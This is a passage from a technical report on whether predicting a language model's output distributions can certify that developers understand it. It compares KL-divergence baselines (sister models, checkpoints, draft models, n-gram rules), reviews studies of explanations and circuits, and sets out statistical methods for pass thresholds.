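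*Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) measured 28 compressed versions of a 35-billion-parameter model and 41 of a 24-billion-parameter one. The KL divergence was 0.064 or less for 17 versions of the first model and 0.027 or less for 16 versions of the second. Among these versions, the divergence no longer helped predict which would score better on benchmarks. It still tended to show how often a version's answers changed between right and wrong, but the gains and losses roughly cancelled out.

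The figure of 0.44 bits per byte is therefore a poor guide for setting a pass threshold, and the figures for fine-tuning and unrelated models may be just as unreliable. The figure for seeds is more reliable because a direct measurement is fairly close to it.

### Sister models during training

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured the KL divergence between sister models one token at a time. They used five seeds of Pythia at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and text covering 4,662 tokens. The models went through four phases:

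- Until about step 16, every model gives all tokens nearly the same probability, and the divergence hardly changes.
- From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is and quickly become more alike.
- From step 256 to 2,000, they start using the context, each in its own way, and move sharply apart. Each model's predictions of real text improve throughout.
- After step 2,000, they slowly become more alike again. This begins at about the time that the models form induction heads, which are circuits that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

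The larger models reconverged faster. The smallest hardly reconverged and ended training about as far apart as they began.

These phases matter for Turner's suggestion that developers should have to pass at regular points during training. Around step 256, a table of average token frequencies would predict the model well, so a pass would show almost nothing about what the developers know. A tolerance that is trivial to meet at that point could be very hard to meet at step 2,000.

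Agreement also depends on the token. Sister models agreed most on common tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of", and least on rare tokens and on nouns, verbs and adjectives. On rare tokens, they were further apart after training than before it. In Fehlauer and colleagues' examples, the divergence was 0.013 where the next token was the word ending "ptions", about 0.41 in the middle of the range, and 2.87 where it was "LEY" in capitals. The largest divergence is more than 200 times the smallest, which an average over ordinary text would not show.

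A sister model can also be atypical. Two of the nine extra seeds of Pythia 410M had sudden jumps in their penalty during training and ended up much further from the others, so Kishino and colleagues excluded both. Fehlauer and colleagues included one of them, which probably raised their average for that size. An examiner with only one sister model could not tell whether it was typical.

### Larger models disagree less

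Ravanbakhsh and colleagues extended the comparison to models of nearly 10 billion parameters. They combined sister models by taking the normalised geometric mean of their probabilities, then measured how much lower the combined prediction's average penalty was than a single model's. This difference, which they call the spread, equals the average KL divergence of the single models from the combined prediction and is zero when all the models agree.

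For similar models, the KL divergence of one from another is about twice the spread, after correcting the spread for the number of models. The table applies this conversion to the models' results on web pages from August 2026, which they are unlikely to have seen in training.

| Sister models | Parameters | Spread (nats per byte) | Approximate KL divergence (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 14 million | 0.047 | 0.44 |
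| Pythia | 405 million | 0.030 | 0.28 |
| Delphi | 447 million | 0.031 | 0.30 |
| DataDecide, trained on web text | 1.3 billion | 0.021 | 0.20 |
| Delphi | 9.7 billion | 0.016 | 0.16 |

For the Pythia model with about 400 million parameters, this comes to 0.086 bits per byte. Kishino and colleagues estimated 0.12 from whole passages of a different text, which is reasonably close given how different the two methods are.

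Within each family, the spread fell as a power of model size, with an exponent between −0.12 and −0.20 for the public models and −0.08 for small models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained to predict one byte at a time. At −0.15, the spread between sister models is about 29% smaller when the models are ten times as large, and halving it takes models about a hundred times as large. Dropping the failed Pythia runs changed the exponent from −0.17 to −0.14.

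Other changes mattered less. In the byte-level models, more training data hardly changed the spread after an early stage. Lengthening the prompt reduced it considerably up to about 16 tokens, but little beyond that. The spread also fell more slowly with size where the next token was hard to predict, so the remaining disagreement between large models is increasingly about open-ended choices.

Sister models share many of their mistakes. The 9.7-billion-parameter Delphi models had an average penalty about 0.55 nats per token higher than the best model Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested on the same pages. A perfect predictor of human text would do at least as well as that best model, so the true distribution of text must be at least that far from Delphi. A sister model is only about 0.16 nats away. It predicts both Delphi's errors and its successes, which nobody could do from knowledge of web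 text alone.

A different generation of a model can also come fairly close. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues paired models of similar size from Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two successive Alibaba releases. Their fitted curve implies a KL divergence of about 0.20 nats per token at 14 billion parameters. These are base models, not yet trained to answer questions or refuse requests, so the gap between two versions of a chat assistant could be quite different.

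### Specialised text

The kind of text can matter as much as model size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also tested sister models on records of chess games, folk tunes in letter notation, chemical formulas as strings and computer-checked mathematics. The spread was higher than on web text, sometimes several times higher. It still fell as models grew, but at a different rate for each kind of text.

An examiner could therefore make a reference model look strong by testing on ordinary web pages, or weak by testing on chess games. If a sister model's divergence is 0.15 on web text and 0.45 on chess, its average on an even mix is 0.30. A developer whose predictions have a divergence of 0.20 on both would have a skill score of 0.33 on the mix but −0.33 on the web text alone.

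### Copies with a shared history

A sister model has to repeat the whole training run. A cheaper method is late branching, in which developers copy a partly trained model and finish training the copy on the remaining data in a different order. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried this with byte-level models of up to about 170 million parameters and found

share of the spread lost ≈ 0.857 × (share of training in common)^0.445

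Two copies of a model that separate halfway through training differ about 63% less than independently trained sister models do. If they separate with a tenth of training left, they differ about 82% less. At the size of the largest Delphi model, these reductions would lower the KL divergence from 0.16 to about 0.06 for the halfway split and 0.03 for the later one, but these estimates deserve little weight because the formula comes from much smaller models.

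Copies made with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, were closer still. Their spread was between a quarter and a half of the spread between copies made by training all the parameters from the same starting point.

Developers may not need to train anything. Kishino and colleagues estimate that in roughly the last third of Pythia's training, checkpoints 1,000 steps apart had a median divergence of 0.011 bits per byte, or about 0.04 nats per token. Companies normally save such checkpoints, so their developers could meet a tolerance of 0.1 by running the last checkpoint before the final one, unless the rules forbid it. Turner's rule on helpers does, because the developers can't predict the checkpoint any better than they can predict the target.

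### A fixed tolerance becomes easier with scale

If larger sister models agree more closely, a fixed tolerance becomes easier to meet by imitation as models grow. The divergence between the largest Delphi models is about 0.16, and it scales with parameter count with an exponent of −0.20. If that trend continued, the divergence would fall to 0.1 at about 100 billion parameters, or at about 220 billion with an exponent of −0.15. Companies already train models of that size, and one public model that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues studied has 671 billion parameters.

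On the same trend, independent sister models would need about 300 trillion parameters to reach a tolerance of 0.02. A copy that branched off in the last tenth of training might reach it at around 100 billion, because branching that late would cut a divergence of 0.1 by 82%, to 0.018.

Turner planned to tighten the tolerance over time, for a different reason, and these results suggest a minimum rate. With an exponent of −0.15, the government would have to lower the tolerance by about 29% for every tenfold increase in model size just to keep it equally far from what a sister model achieves. A skill score against a sister model would adjust automatically, but it would require a second training run.

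These measurements are easy to make. Engineers who compress models already use standard software to compare the next-token distributions of a compressed model and the original. *Shifter Quantization* (2026), for example, scores each model this way at 147,900 positions in 580 passages. An examiner could run the same comparison with any reference model that has the same vocabulary as the target.

### N-gram rules and draft models

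Corpus statistics are much further from the target than any sister model of useful size. Even on children's stories, Nguyen's n-gram rule had a KL divergence of at least 0.43 nats.

Small language models come between these extremes, and companies have a commercial reason to make them good predictors of larger ones. In speculative decoding, a small draft model proposes the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single run. The software keeps each proposed token with probability min(1, p/q), where p is the token's probability under the large model and q is its probability under the draft model. After a rejection, it draws a replacement so that the output has exactly the same distribution as if the large model had written it alone. The closer the draft model's predictions are to the large model's, the more tokens the software keeps and the faster the answer appears.

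The expected acceptance rate for one token is

Σ min(p, q) = 1 − total variation

The rate is 0.90 in the sleeping cat example. Helcig and colleagues borrowed it to measure how faithful a compressed model is. Their copy of Llama 3.1 had a rate of 0.994, so its average total variation was about 0.006. For a KL divergence of 0.004, Pinsker's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.045 on total variation, so the bound can be very loose.

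The same formula gives Nguyen's n-gram rule an acceptance rate of 53% on the stories and 40% on Wikipedia. It also gives a quick check on a draft model, since a company that uses one can record how often the large model accepts its tokens. With Pinsker's inequality, an average acceptance rate of a gives

average KL divergence ≥ 2(1 − a)²

A draft model with an acceptance rate of 70% has a divergence of at least 0.18 nats per token, so it would fail at a tolerance of 0.1. At 80% the minimum is 0.08, so it might pass. It could pass at a tolerance of 0.02 only if its acceptance rate were at least 90%.

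A high acceptance rate alone doesn't show that a draft model would pass. If the draft model gives almost no probability to a token that the large model produces 1% of the time, the acceptance rate falls by only one percentage point, however large the KL divergence becomes. Recorded rates are also useful only if the software samples from the same p that the test uses, rather than, for example, always taking the most probable token.

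### The noise floor

The noise floor comes from rounding. Computers round the result of each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order can depend on the hardware and on how many other users' requests a server processes at the same time.

The size of this effect can be estimated from the number format. BF16, a common 16-bit format, can represent values between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. Rounding a model's final scores to those steps produces errors with a variance of about 0.0013. For errors this small, the KL divergence is at most about half the variance, or 0.0007 nats. If the scores lie between 8 and 16, the steps are half as large and the limit is about 0.0002 nats. Rounding inside the network could add to this, particularly in models that send each token to only some of their parts, because a tiny change can alter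 which parts are used.

*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* shows that such rounding can matter. Converting the models' scores to BF16 before the calculation changed the measured divergence of 8-bit models by 31 to 124%, so rounding had about as large an effect as compression. For 4-bit models, whose divergence was far larger, most methods of calculation agreed to within 0.1%. In a separate test on single layers, a standard PyTorch function in half precision gave negative averages for 24 layers, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

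An examiner should therefore take the scores in the format the model produced and do the remaining arithmetic in high precision. The examiner should also run some prompts several times, on the same servers and at the same load as the real test, to measure that model's floor. A floor near 0.001 would hardly affect a tolerance of 0.1 or 0.02, but it would make a tolerance of 0.001 meaningless.

The noise floor is different from the variation users notice when they ask the same question twice. Helcig and colleagues point out that the benchmark scores of uncompressed models vary by about 1% from run to run. This happens because software draws tokens at random, even though the distribution it draws from can be identical each time.

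### From the noise floor to corpus statistics

The table gives the main figures in nats per token. They come from different models, and nearly all were measured on text that people wrote. Applying the chain rule requires text that the target model wrote, and the distances on that text could be larger or smaller. A regulator could use the table to choose a rough range for a tolerance, but would have to measure again on the actual target and prompts.

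| Prediction | Average KL divergence | Source | Comparable with a next-token tolerance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target model with its final scores rounded | Up to about 0.0007 | Calculation | Only as a rough size |
| Llama 3.1 8B at 5.59 bits per parameter | 0.004 | Helcig and colleagues | Nearly; ten top tokens only |
| Compressed copies with near-original benchmark scores | Up to 0.027 or 0.064, depending on the model | Nikolić and colleagues | Yes |
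| Checkpoint 1,000 steps earlier | 0.04 | Kishino and colleagues | Roughly; estimated from whole passages |
| Draft model with 80% acceptance | At least 0.08 | Calculation | Yes, as a minimum |
| Sister model, 9.7 billion parameters | 0.16 | Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Roughly; converted from spread |
| Another generation, 14 billion parameters | 0.20 | Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Roughly; from a fitted curve |
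| Sister model, about 400 million parameters | 0.28 | Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Roughly; converted from spread |
| The same, from whole passages | 0.39 | Kishino and colleagues | Roughly |
| N-gram rule, children's stories | At least 0.43 | Nguyen | Yes, as a minimum |
| N-gram rule, Wikipedia | At least 0.72 | Nguyen | Yes, as a minimum |
| Model before fine-tuning | 1.3 | Kishino and colleagues | No; probably too high |
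| Unrelated model | 7.2 | Kishino and colleagues | No; far too high |

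## Whether beating a reference model shows understanding

Hubinger's simplest objection is that developers could train another model like the target and watch what it does, which would let them predict the target well without understanding it any better. A sister model with nearly 10 billion parameters is only about 0.16 nats per token from its target, so anyone who could afford a second training run would pass at a tolerance of 0.2 nats per token.

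A skill score against a sister model seems to solve this, because copying the sister earns a score of zero. But developers can beat one sister model by training several. Suppose each model's log-probabilities consist of a prediction that all the sisters share plus a small random deviation of its own. The divergence between the target and one sister then comes from two deviations of about the same size. Averaging the log-probabilities of m sisters shrinks the sisters' part, and the divergence becomes

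divergence of the average = divergence of one sister × (1 + 1/m) / 2

With four sisters, 0.16 falls to 0.10, a skill score of about 0.38 against a single sister. With more sisters, it approaches 0.5. Developers could raise it further by training the sisters on probabilities the target produced before the test. So even a fairly high skill score against a reference model could come from computing power alone.

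### Turner's replies

Turner's main reply was that the rule on helpers excludes a sister model, because predicting its outputs would be about as hard as predicting the target's.

One commenter on Turner's post proposed a way around the rule. Anyone can predict a single matrix multiplication by memorising the weights, and the ReLU function is trivial to predict, so a developer could get each small step approved and chain them into the whole network. This example did not worry Turner, who had suggested elsewhere in the discussion that developers should also have to predict the output of any combination of helpers. That requirement closes the loophole but makes the rule very strict. Nobody can work out in their head what a statistical formula with a few hundred fitted weights will produce, so an examiner would have to decide which ordinary software counts as a helper AI.

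Turner supported the claim that precise prediction requires modelling the circuits by comparing people who predict a model to language models that predict text. Language models build a picture of the world that produced their training text, and people who work hard at predicting a model should likewise form a partial picture of that model. But the comparison also supports Hubinger, because a language model can learn to predict text without any person learning anything. If a program makes the predictions, the picture may exist only inside the program.

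As Turner conceded, many algorithms might fit 200 distributions within a tolerance. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, those distributions contain ten million probabilities, while a model with 8 billion parameters has 800 times as many parameters. Even unlimited prompts would not determine a unique set of weights, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. That ambiguity is harmless, but ambiguity would matter more if two conflicting explanations of what a network computes both fitted it.

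### Many explanations of one network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) looked for such disagreements in networks small enough to check exhaustively. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They tried every way of deleting parts of the network and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of interpreting its neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that were consistent with the neurons' activity. Each circuit had 536 interpretations on average, which gave more than 45,000 explanations in all, and most were incompatible with one another.

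The median number of these explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five. The number fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network to compute several gates at once, but adding gates beyond four did not noticeably reduce it further. This is only mildly encouraging for language models, which do far more than four things at once.

*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), a paper on larger models, gives a reason to expect the same problem there. It proves, under mild assumptions, that one task can have several circuits that share few parts and match the model's behaviour equally well. Each connection adds a little to the output, and with so many possible combinations, some very different ones add up to nearly the same total.

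Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found something similar in three language models with between 1 and 2 billion parameters. One model answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Yavuz replaced the activity of 12 neurons with their activity on a simpler question whose answer is "Simba", the model answered "Simba" to the riddle too. Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons and did the same for other two-step questions. The full group of neurons changed the preferred answer on 10 questions in one model, 10 in another and 8 in the third. On 3, 7 and 7 of these questions, respectively, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preferred answer.

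Méloux and colleagues note that someone who wants only to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. In Turner's test, two explanations that give the same predictions on every prompt are equally useful. A problem arises when they agree on the test prompts but disagree on others. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found on one variant of a task was faithful to another variant in fewer than half of the pairs tested. An explanation could therefore fit 200 prompts and fail when someone words the same request differently. Fresh prompts reduce this risk only if they vary as real requests do.

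### ALMANACS

A reference model alone might get a good score, so an examiner can check what developers' explanations add by giving those explanations to the reference model. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) ran this kind of experiment on yes-or-no questions. They used GPT-4 as the predictor and scored it by the KL divergence between the target model's probability of "yes" and GPT-4's prediction of that probability.

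The questions cover 12 topics related to safety, including power seeking, sycophancy and hiring decisions. Each topic has 15 templates, short scenarios with five gaps and 15 possible phrases for each gap. The training questions use only some of the phrases, while the test questions also use new ones, so a predictor can't do well just by interpolating between the training answers. Mills and colleagues avoided questions with correct answers, because a predictor that can do calculus could predict a model's answers to calculus questions without any information about the model.

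For each test question, GPT-4 received the ten most similar training questions from the same template, with the target's probabilities and an explanation of each answer. It never received an explanation for the test question, which might have revealed the answer. In the control, it received the same questions and probabilities without explanations.

Mills and colleagues tested four kinds of explanation:

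- Counterfactuals are similar questions that the target answered differently.
- Rationalizations are the target's own written reasons for its answers.
- Attention and Integrated Gradients are two ways of listing the words that most influenced an answer.

The target models were Flan-Alpaca (3 billion parameters) and Vicuna (7 billion). The table gives the average divergences and the resulting skill scores, first against the average training answer and then against the control.

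| Predictor | Flan-Alpaca: KL | Skill against average | Skill against control | Vicuna: KL | Skill against average | Skill against control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average training answer | 0.15 | 0 | −0.50 | 0.17 | 0 | −1.13 |
| Answer to the nearest training question | 0.21 | −0.40 | −1.10 | 0.16 | 0.06 | −1.00 |
| Logistic regression | 0.11 | 0.27 | −0.10 | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.13 |
| GPT-4, no explanations (control) | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0 |
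| GPT-4, counterfactuals | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0 |
| GPT-4, rationalizations | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.41 | −0.25 |
| GPT-4, attention | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0 |
| GPT-4, Integrated Gradients | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.47 | −0.13 |

Every kind of explanation seems to work when the baseline is the average answer, with skill scores of 0.33 to 0.53, but almost all of that skill disappears when the baseline is the control. The only positive score against the control, 0.10 for counterfactuals, could be mostly due to rounding, since the errors behind it, 0.09 and 0.10, might be 0.094 and 0.096 before rounding. A fixed tolerance would have been as misleading as the weak average-answer baseline. With a tolerance of 0.12, GPT-4 without explanations would pass for both targets, and so would logistic regression, a simple statistical formula fitted to the training answers.

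The −0.25 for rationalizations comes almost entirely from questions about situational awareness, where Vicuna's written reasons raised the divergence from 0.12 to 0.27. The reasons made practically no difference across the other eleven topics.

To check whether these results only meant that GPT-4 could not use explanations, Mills and colleagues replaced the target with a simple formula they had written, so that they could give GPT-4 explanations they knew were accurate. Without an explanation, GPT-4's divergence was 0.54, worse than the 0.41 for the average answer. A vague description of the formula lowered GPT-4's divergence to 0.30, and the exact weights lowered it to 0.16, so GPT-4 could use a good explanation of a simple system. Ten people also made predictions for a sample of the questions. No kind of explanation clearly improved their overall results either, and GPT-4 did better than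 they did on almost every task.

In Turner's terms, the control is a reference model that has seen a few of the target's past answers. Developers will have seen many more, so an examiner should let the reference model learn from those answers too. Otherwise developers could beat it because they had seen more of the target's behaviour, without knowing how the target works.

### Newer prediction tests

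Flan-Alpaca and Vicuna are small models from 2023, and explanations from newer models have done better. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, to answer a question and explain the answer. Five other models then predicted the answer to a similar question, with and without the explanation. A typical pair described two patients who differed in one or two details, and the question was whether each had heart disease. Mayne and colleagues measured

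(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

This is a skill score with the control as its baseline and the share of wrong predictions as its error. It ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. The task is easier than ALMANACS in one respect, because the predictor reads an explanation for a question nearly identical to the test question. For 5 to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation.

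Hong and Roth (2026) found in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* that explanations raised a weaker predictor's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15. The stronger model could already predict more of the answers. An examiner who used a weak reference model would therefore give developers credit for predictions that a better reference model gets right without help.

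A strong reference model can even predict the target's mistakes. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a text classifier would label passages. They deliberately chose passages half of which the classifier got wrong, so a predictor that always gave the correct label would score 0.5. Given only a task description and the label names, the models scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they must have predicted at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Adding explanations improved their scores only slightly. When the researchers hid the labels behind names such as "Class_1", the best explanation only revealed what each name stood for.

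*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested tools that read a model's internal activity. The study started with odd behaviour that models showed in ordinary conversations, such as Gemma-3-27B misstating the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. When an automated investigator renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in 1 of 30.

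The predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, read the conversation and estimated the chance that a proposed edit to the prompt would change the behaviour. It could also query three tools that describe activity inside the target model. None of the tools improved its predictions for either target model, and the same was true with GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro as predictors. The tools' outputs often mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but hardly ever connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output stated the connection only 0.6% of the time.

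The same kinds of tools had clearly helped in earlier experiments, where researchers had deliberately trained a strange behaviour into a model. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that such training leaves unusual activity that is easy to spot, while natural behaviour depends on ordinary features of the prompt. This makes it less likely that today's tools would help developers beat a strong reference model, although they might still help with predicting whole distributions, which this experiment did not test.

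Karvonen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict their own behaviour and each other's. Each model learned to predict the other as well as the other learned to predict itself. This supports Hubinger's objection, since an unrelated model matched the target after training on examples. By contrast, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations helped predictors more than those of other models that had given the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, cites further evidence against a self-prediction advantage, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

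### Predicting the effect of edits

Editing the target's internal activity, as Turner suggests, would make the test harder. The examiner might switch off an attention head (a part that moves information between positions in the text), insert activity recorded on another prompt, or add a fixed pattern to the activity. Corpus statistics should then help much less, because ordinary text doesn't show what a language model writes when one of its parts is switched off.

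An independently trained sister model would probably help less too. Sister models start from different random parameters, so the fifth head in the tenth layer may do a different job in each. Developers who copied the edit across might disturb the wrong thing, so they would first have to find the part of the sister that does the same job. That might teach them something, but a program could also find the part by comparing patterns of activity. A late branch or an earlier checkpoint is a bigger problem, because most of its parts should still be in the same places. Developers could copy the edit, run that model and read off an answer.

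Li, Guo and colleagues came close to running this test in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025). They gave Qwen3-8B the start of a factual sentence, such as "Paris is the capital of", and replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a sentence about another subject, such as Rome. They then trained models to predict whether the most likely answer would change, and to what. The trained models received the inserted activity as part of their input.

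| Predictor | Both parts right | Skill against the untrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on examples | 54.1% | 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on examples | 64.0% | 0.62 |

The skill scores use the share of wrong answers as the error. Most of the improvement came from training on examples, and a model from another company achieved most of that improvement. So a program can learn to predict the effects of edits without any person understanding them, at least when the edits resemble those it trained on. The trained copy of the target still had a skill score of 0.22 against Llama-3.1-8B, but that advantage came from using a copy of the target as the predictor, which was Hubinger's concern.

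In another experiment, Li and colleagues trained models to describe what patterns of activity inside Llama-3.1-8B represent. The previous release, Llama-3-8B, did about as well as Llama-3.1-8B on most measures. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B did worse on ordinary activity, even after extra training to align its activity with that of Llama-3.1-8B. Similarity to the target model seems to matter more than size, so edits would not stop a company from using an earlier version of its own model.

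Tests that involve edits to the model also need their own baseline. Suppose switching off one attention head changes the target distribution by only 0.05 nats on average. With a tolerance of 0.1 nats, developers could pass by ignoring the edit and predicting the unedited model's distribution. The examiner could give everyone that distribution and use it as the baseline, so that developers score above it only by predicting the edit's effect. The examiner should also choose edits that change the output substantially, and vary them enough that a program trained on past edits can't easily predict the effects of new ones.

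In the comments on *Towards understanding-based safety evaluations*, Hubinger proposed a similar test in which developers would have to remove a particular behaviour only by deleting training data. Passing would show that they know what the model learned from which examples. Hubinger accepted that retraining a large model each time would be far too expensive. Developers might also pass by finding the right data through trial and error on smaller models.

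### Explanations that replace part of a model

Researchers can also test an explanation by running it in place of the part of the model it explains and comparing the outputs with those of the original model. This resembles Turner's test with the explanation as the predictor, and the choice of baseline matters just as much.

Paulo and Belrose's written explanations did barely better than setting the output of the layer they replaced to zero, mainly because of false alarms. Only 32 of the 32,768 features are active at a time, so a predictor that wrongly marks 1% of the inactive ones as active adds more than 300 false features. The actual error rate was about 20%, which adds more than 6,000. They corrected for this by forcing the predictions to be zero as often as the true values were, but that also removed many active features.

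When researchers test a circuit, the result can depend heavily on what they put in place of the parts they remove. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compares three choices: zero, the part's average output, and its output on a different prompt. Replacing the circuit's own parts changed the model's prediction in 74 to 81% of cases, depending on the choice. When everything else was replaced instead, the prediction stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros, but in only 5% with averages and 3% with outputs from other prompts. The circuit was necessary for most predictions but seldom sufficient, and a test that used only zeros would have made it seem sufficient far more often.

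Setting neurons' activity to zero can also make them look more meaningful than they are. Yavuz found 12 neurons that seemed to matter for questions about capital cities. Zeroing them reduced the model's preference for the correct answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the original 12 neurons' activity with their activity on other capital questions changed nothing. They could not have been storing the answers, because their activity was nearly the same on every question, and random neurons were too weak a baseline to reveal this.

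A circuit may also be too general to explain a particular task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) finds that circuits made of large components share most of their parts across tasks. Circuits made of single neurons differ between tasks, but they also differ between examples of the same task.

Even a perfect match would not show understanding if the explanation could be as large as the model. Hubinger made this objection to causal scrubbing, a method that replaces whatever is irrelevant according to an explanation and checks whether the model still behaves the same. An explanation in which the entire model is relevant to everything would always pass. A commenter replied that the research group Redwood was experimenting with a penalty for larger explanations. Redwood also had an adversary look for supposedly unimportant parts that could still change the output.

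## Whether a pass could be luck or gaming

Developers who understand nothing about a model could still pass if the examiner happened to draw easy prompts, or if the developers had built the model to be predictable under test conditions. Statisticians have good methods for dealing with luck. Gaming is harder to prevent because the developers control the model and know the scoring rule in advance.

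### The same prompts for everyone

Divergences vary widely from prompt to prompt. Fehlauer and colleagues found values from about 0.01 to 2.9 nats between sister models. This variation was small early in training and grew once the models started using context. If the developers and the baseline had different prompts, whichever had to predict more word endings would have an advantage.

The examiner should therefore give both the same prompts and subtract one divergence from the other on each prompt. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any comparison of two language models. It helps because the same prompts tend to be hard for both:

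variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the developers' divergences and the baseline's each have a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, and their correlation on the same prompts is 0.82, the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.3 nats. It would be 0.71 nats if the two were scored on different prompts.

The standard error of the average difference is the standard deviation of the per-prompt differences divided by the square root of the number of prompts. With 200 prompts and a standard deviation of 0.3, it is 0.021, so a 95% interval extends about 0.042 either side of the average. If the baseline averages 0.10 and the developers 0.08, the interval for the developers' advantage runs from −0.022 to 0.062. That includes zero, so their skill score of 0.20 could easily be luck.

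Narrowing the interval to plus or minus 0.02 takes about 865 prompts, or about 4,800 without pairing. Even with 865, a true advantage of 0.02 would be statistically significant only about half the time. Miller gives a formula for planning the test, which for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference is

number of prompts = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / difference)²

Here it comes to about 1,770 prompts. A program can predict that many distributions, but a team working by hand probably can't.

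Reading p does remove one source of noise, the randomness of the model's answers. In Miller's example of a multiple-choice test, using the probabilities instead of one sampled answer cuts the variance by two-thirds. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly reports that averaging over repeated answers on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, cut the standard error of a paired comparison from about 4 percentage points to 1 or 2.

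### Tokens from one text

These calculations assume that the prompts are independent. Two positions in the same text share a subject, style and language, so a predictor that does badly at one will often do badly at the other.

Miller measured how much this matters on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times as large, so the questions were worth only about 1,000 independent ones. If an examiner takes m positions from each text and their differences have a correlation of r, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

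1 + (m − 1) r

With ten positions from each of 20 texts and a correlation of 0.3 between positions in the same text, the variance is 3.7 times what it would be if all the positions were independent. The 200 positions are equivalent to about 54 independent ones, and the standard error rises from 0.021 to 0.041.

This is easy to fix if the target model writes the texts. The examiner can generate 10,000 continuations of similar length and draw 200 positions from the whole pool, so that only about two pairs of positions share a text. An examiner who has to reuse texts should compute the interval by resampling whole texts. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly resamples whole questions, because its paraphrases of one question are not independent.

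### When a few prompts dominate

An average KL divergence may depend on a handful of prompts. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared a 32-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The two versions had almost identical distributions at more than 83% of positions under one training method and more than 98% under another. Training on example answers changed many more positions. The team measured the differences with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, partly because it cannot exceed 0.69 nats, which keeps extreme values from dominating.

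Suppose developers predict a retrained model's outputs by assuming that retraining changed nothing. The divergence between their predictions and the model's outputs is zero at 98% of positions and 1 nat at the other 2%, so the true average is 0.02 nats. They should fail a test with a tolerance of 0.01 nats. But a random sample of 200 positions has a 24% chance of including two or fewer of the changed ones, in which case the developers pass. With 2,000 positions, their chance of passing is below 0.1%.

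An interval does not fully solve this problem, because a sample that misses the large errors also gives too small a standard deviation. In this example, the upper end of an ordinary 95% interval falls below the true average about 9% of the time, instead of the intended 2.5%. A bounded score helps when the rare errors are enormous, but it doesn't help the examiner find them. The examiner can at least publish the five worst prompts' share of the total penalty, as a warning that the average may be unreliable.

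### An average below the threshold

Showing that the whole confidence interval is below the tolerance is much stronger evidence than showing that the average is, and drug regulators require the stronger evidence. When a company wants to show that a new drug is not much worse than an existing one, it sets the largest acceptable shortfall in advance, called the non-inferiority margin. It succeeds only if the entire 95% confidence interval for the shortfall is below that margin. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on the Choice of the Non-Inferiority Margin* (2005) explains that if two drugs are equally good, the new one will look better half the time, however large the trial.

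The same is true of developers whose real average equals the tolerance. The table shows their chance of passing at a tolerance of 0.1, if divergences have a standard deviation of 0.3 and the average roughly follows a bell curve.

| True average | Average below 0.1, 200 prompts | Interval below 0.1, 200 prompts | Interval below 0.1, 2,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 83% | 15% | 85% |
| 0.10 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
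| 0.12 | 17% | 0.2% | Almost 0 |

The interval rule gives good developers a reason to want a longer test, because they can pass with a measured average of up to 0.087 on 2,000 prompts but only up to 0.058 on 200. The 2005 guideline adds that a small study does not justify a wider margin, so an examiner who can run only 200 prompts should not loosen the tolerance. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) similarly treats the certification of language models as a hypothesis test on the true failure rate.

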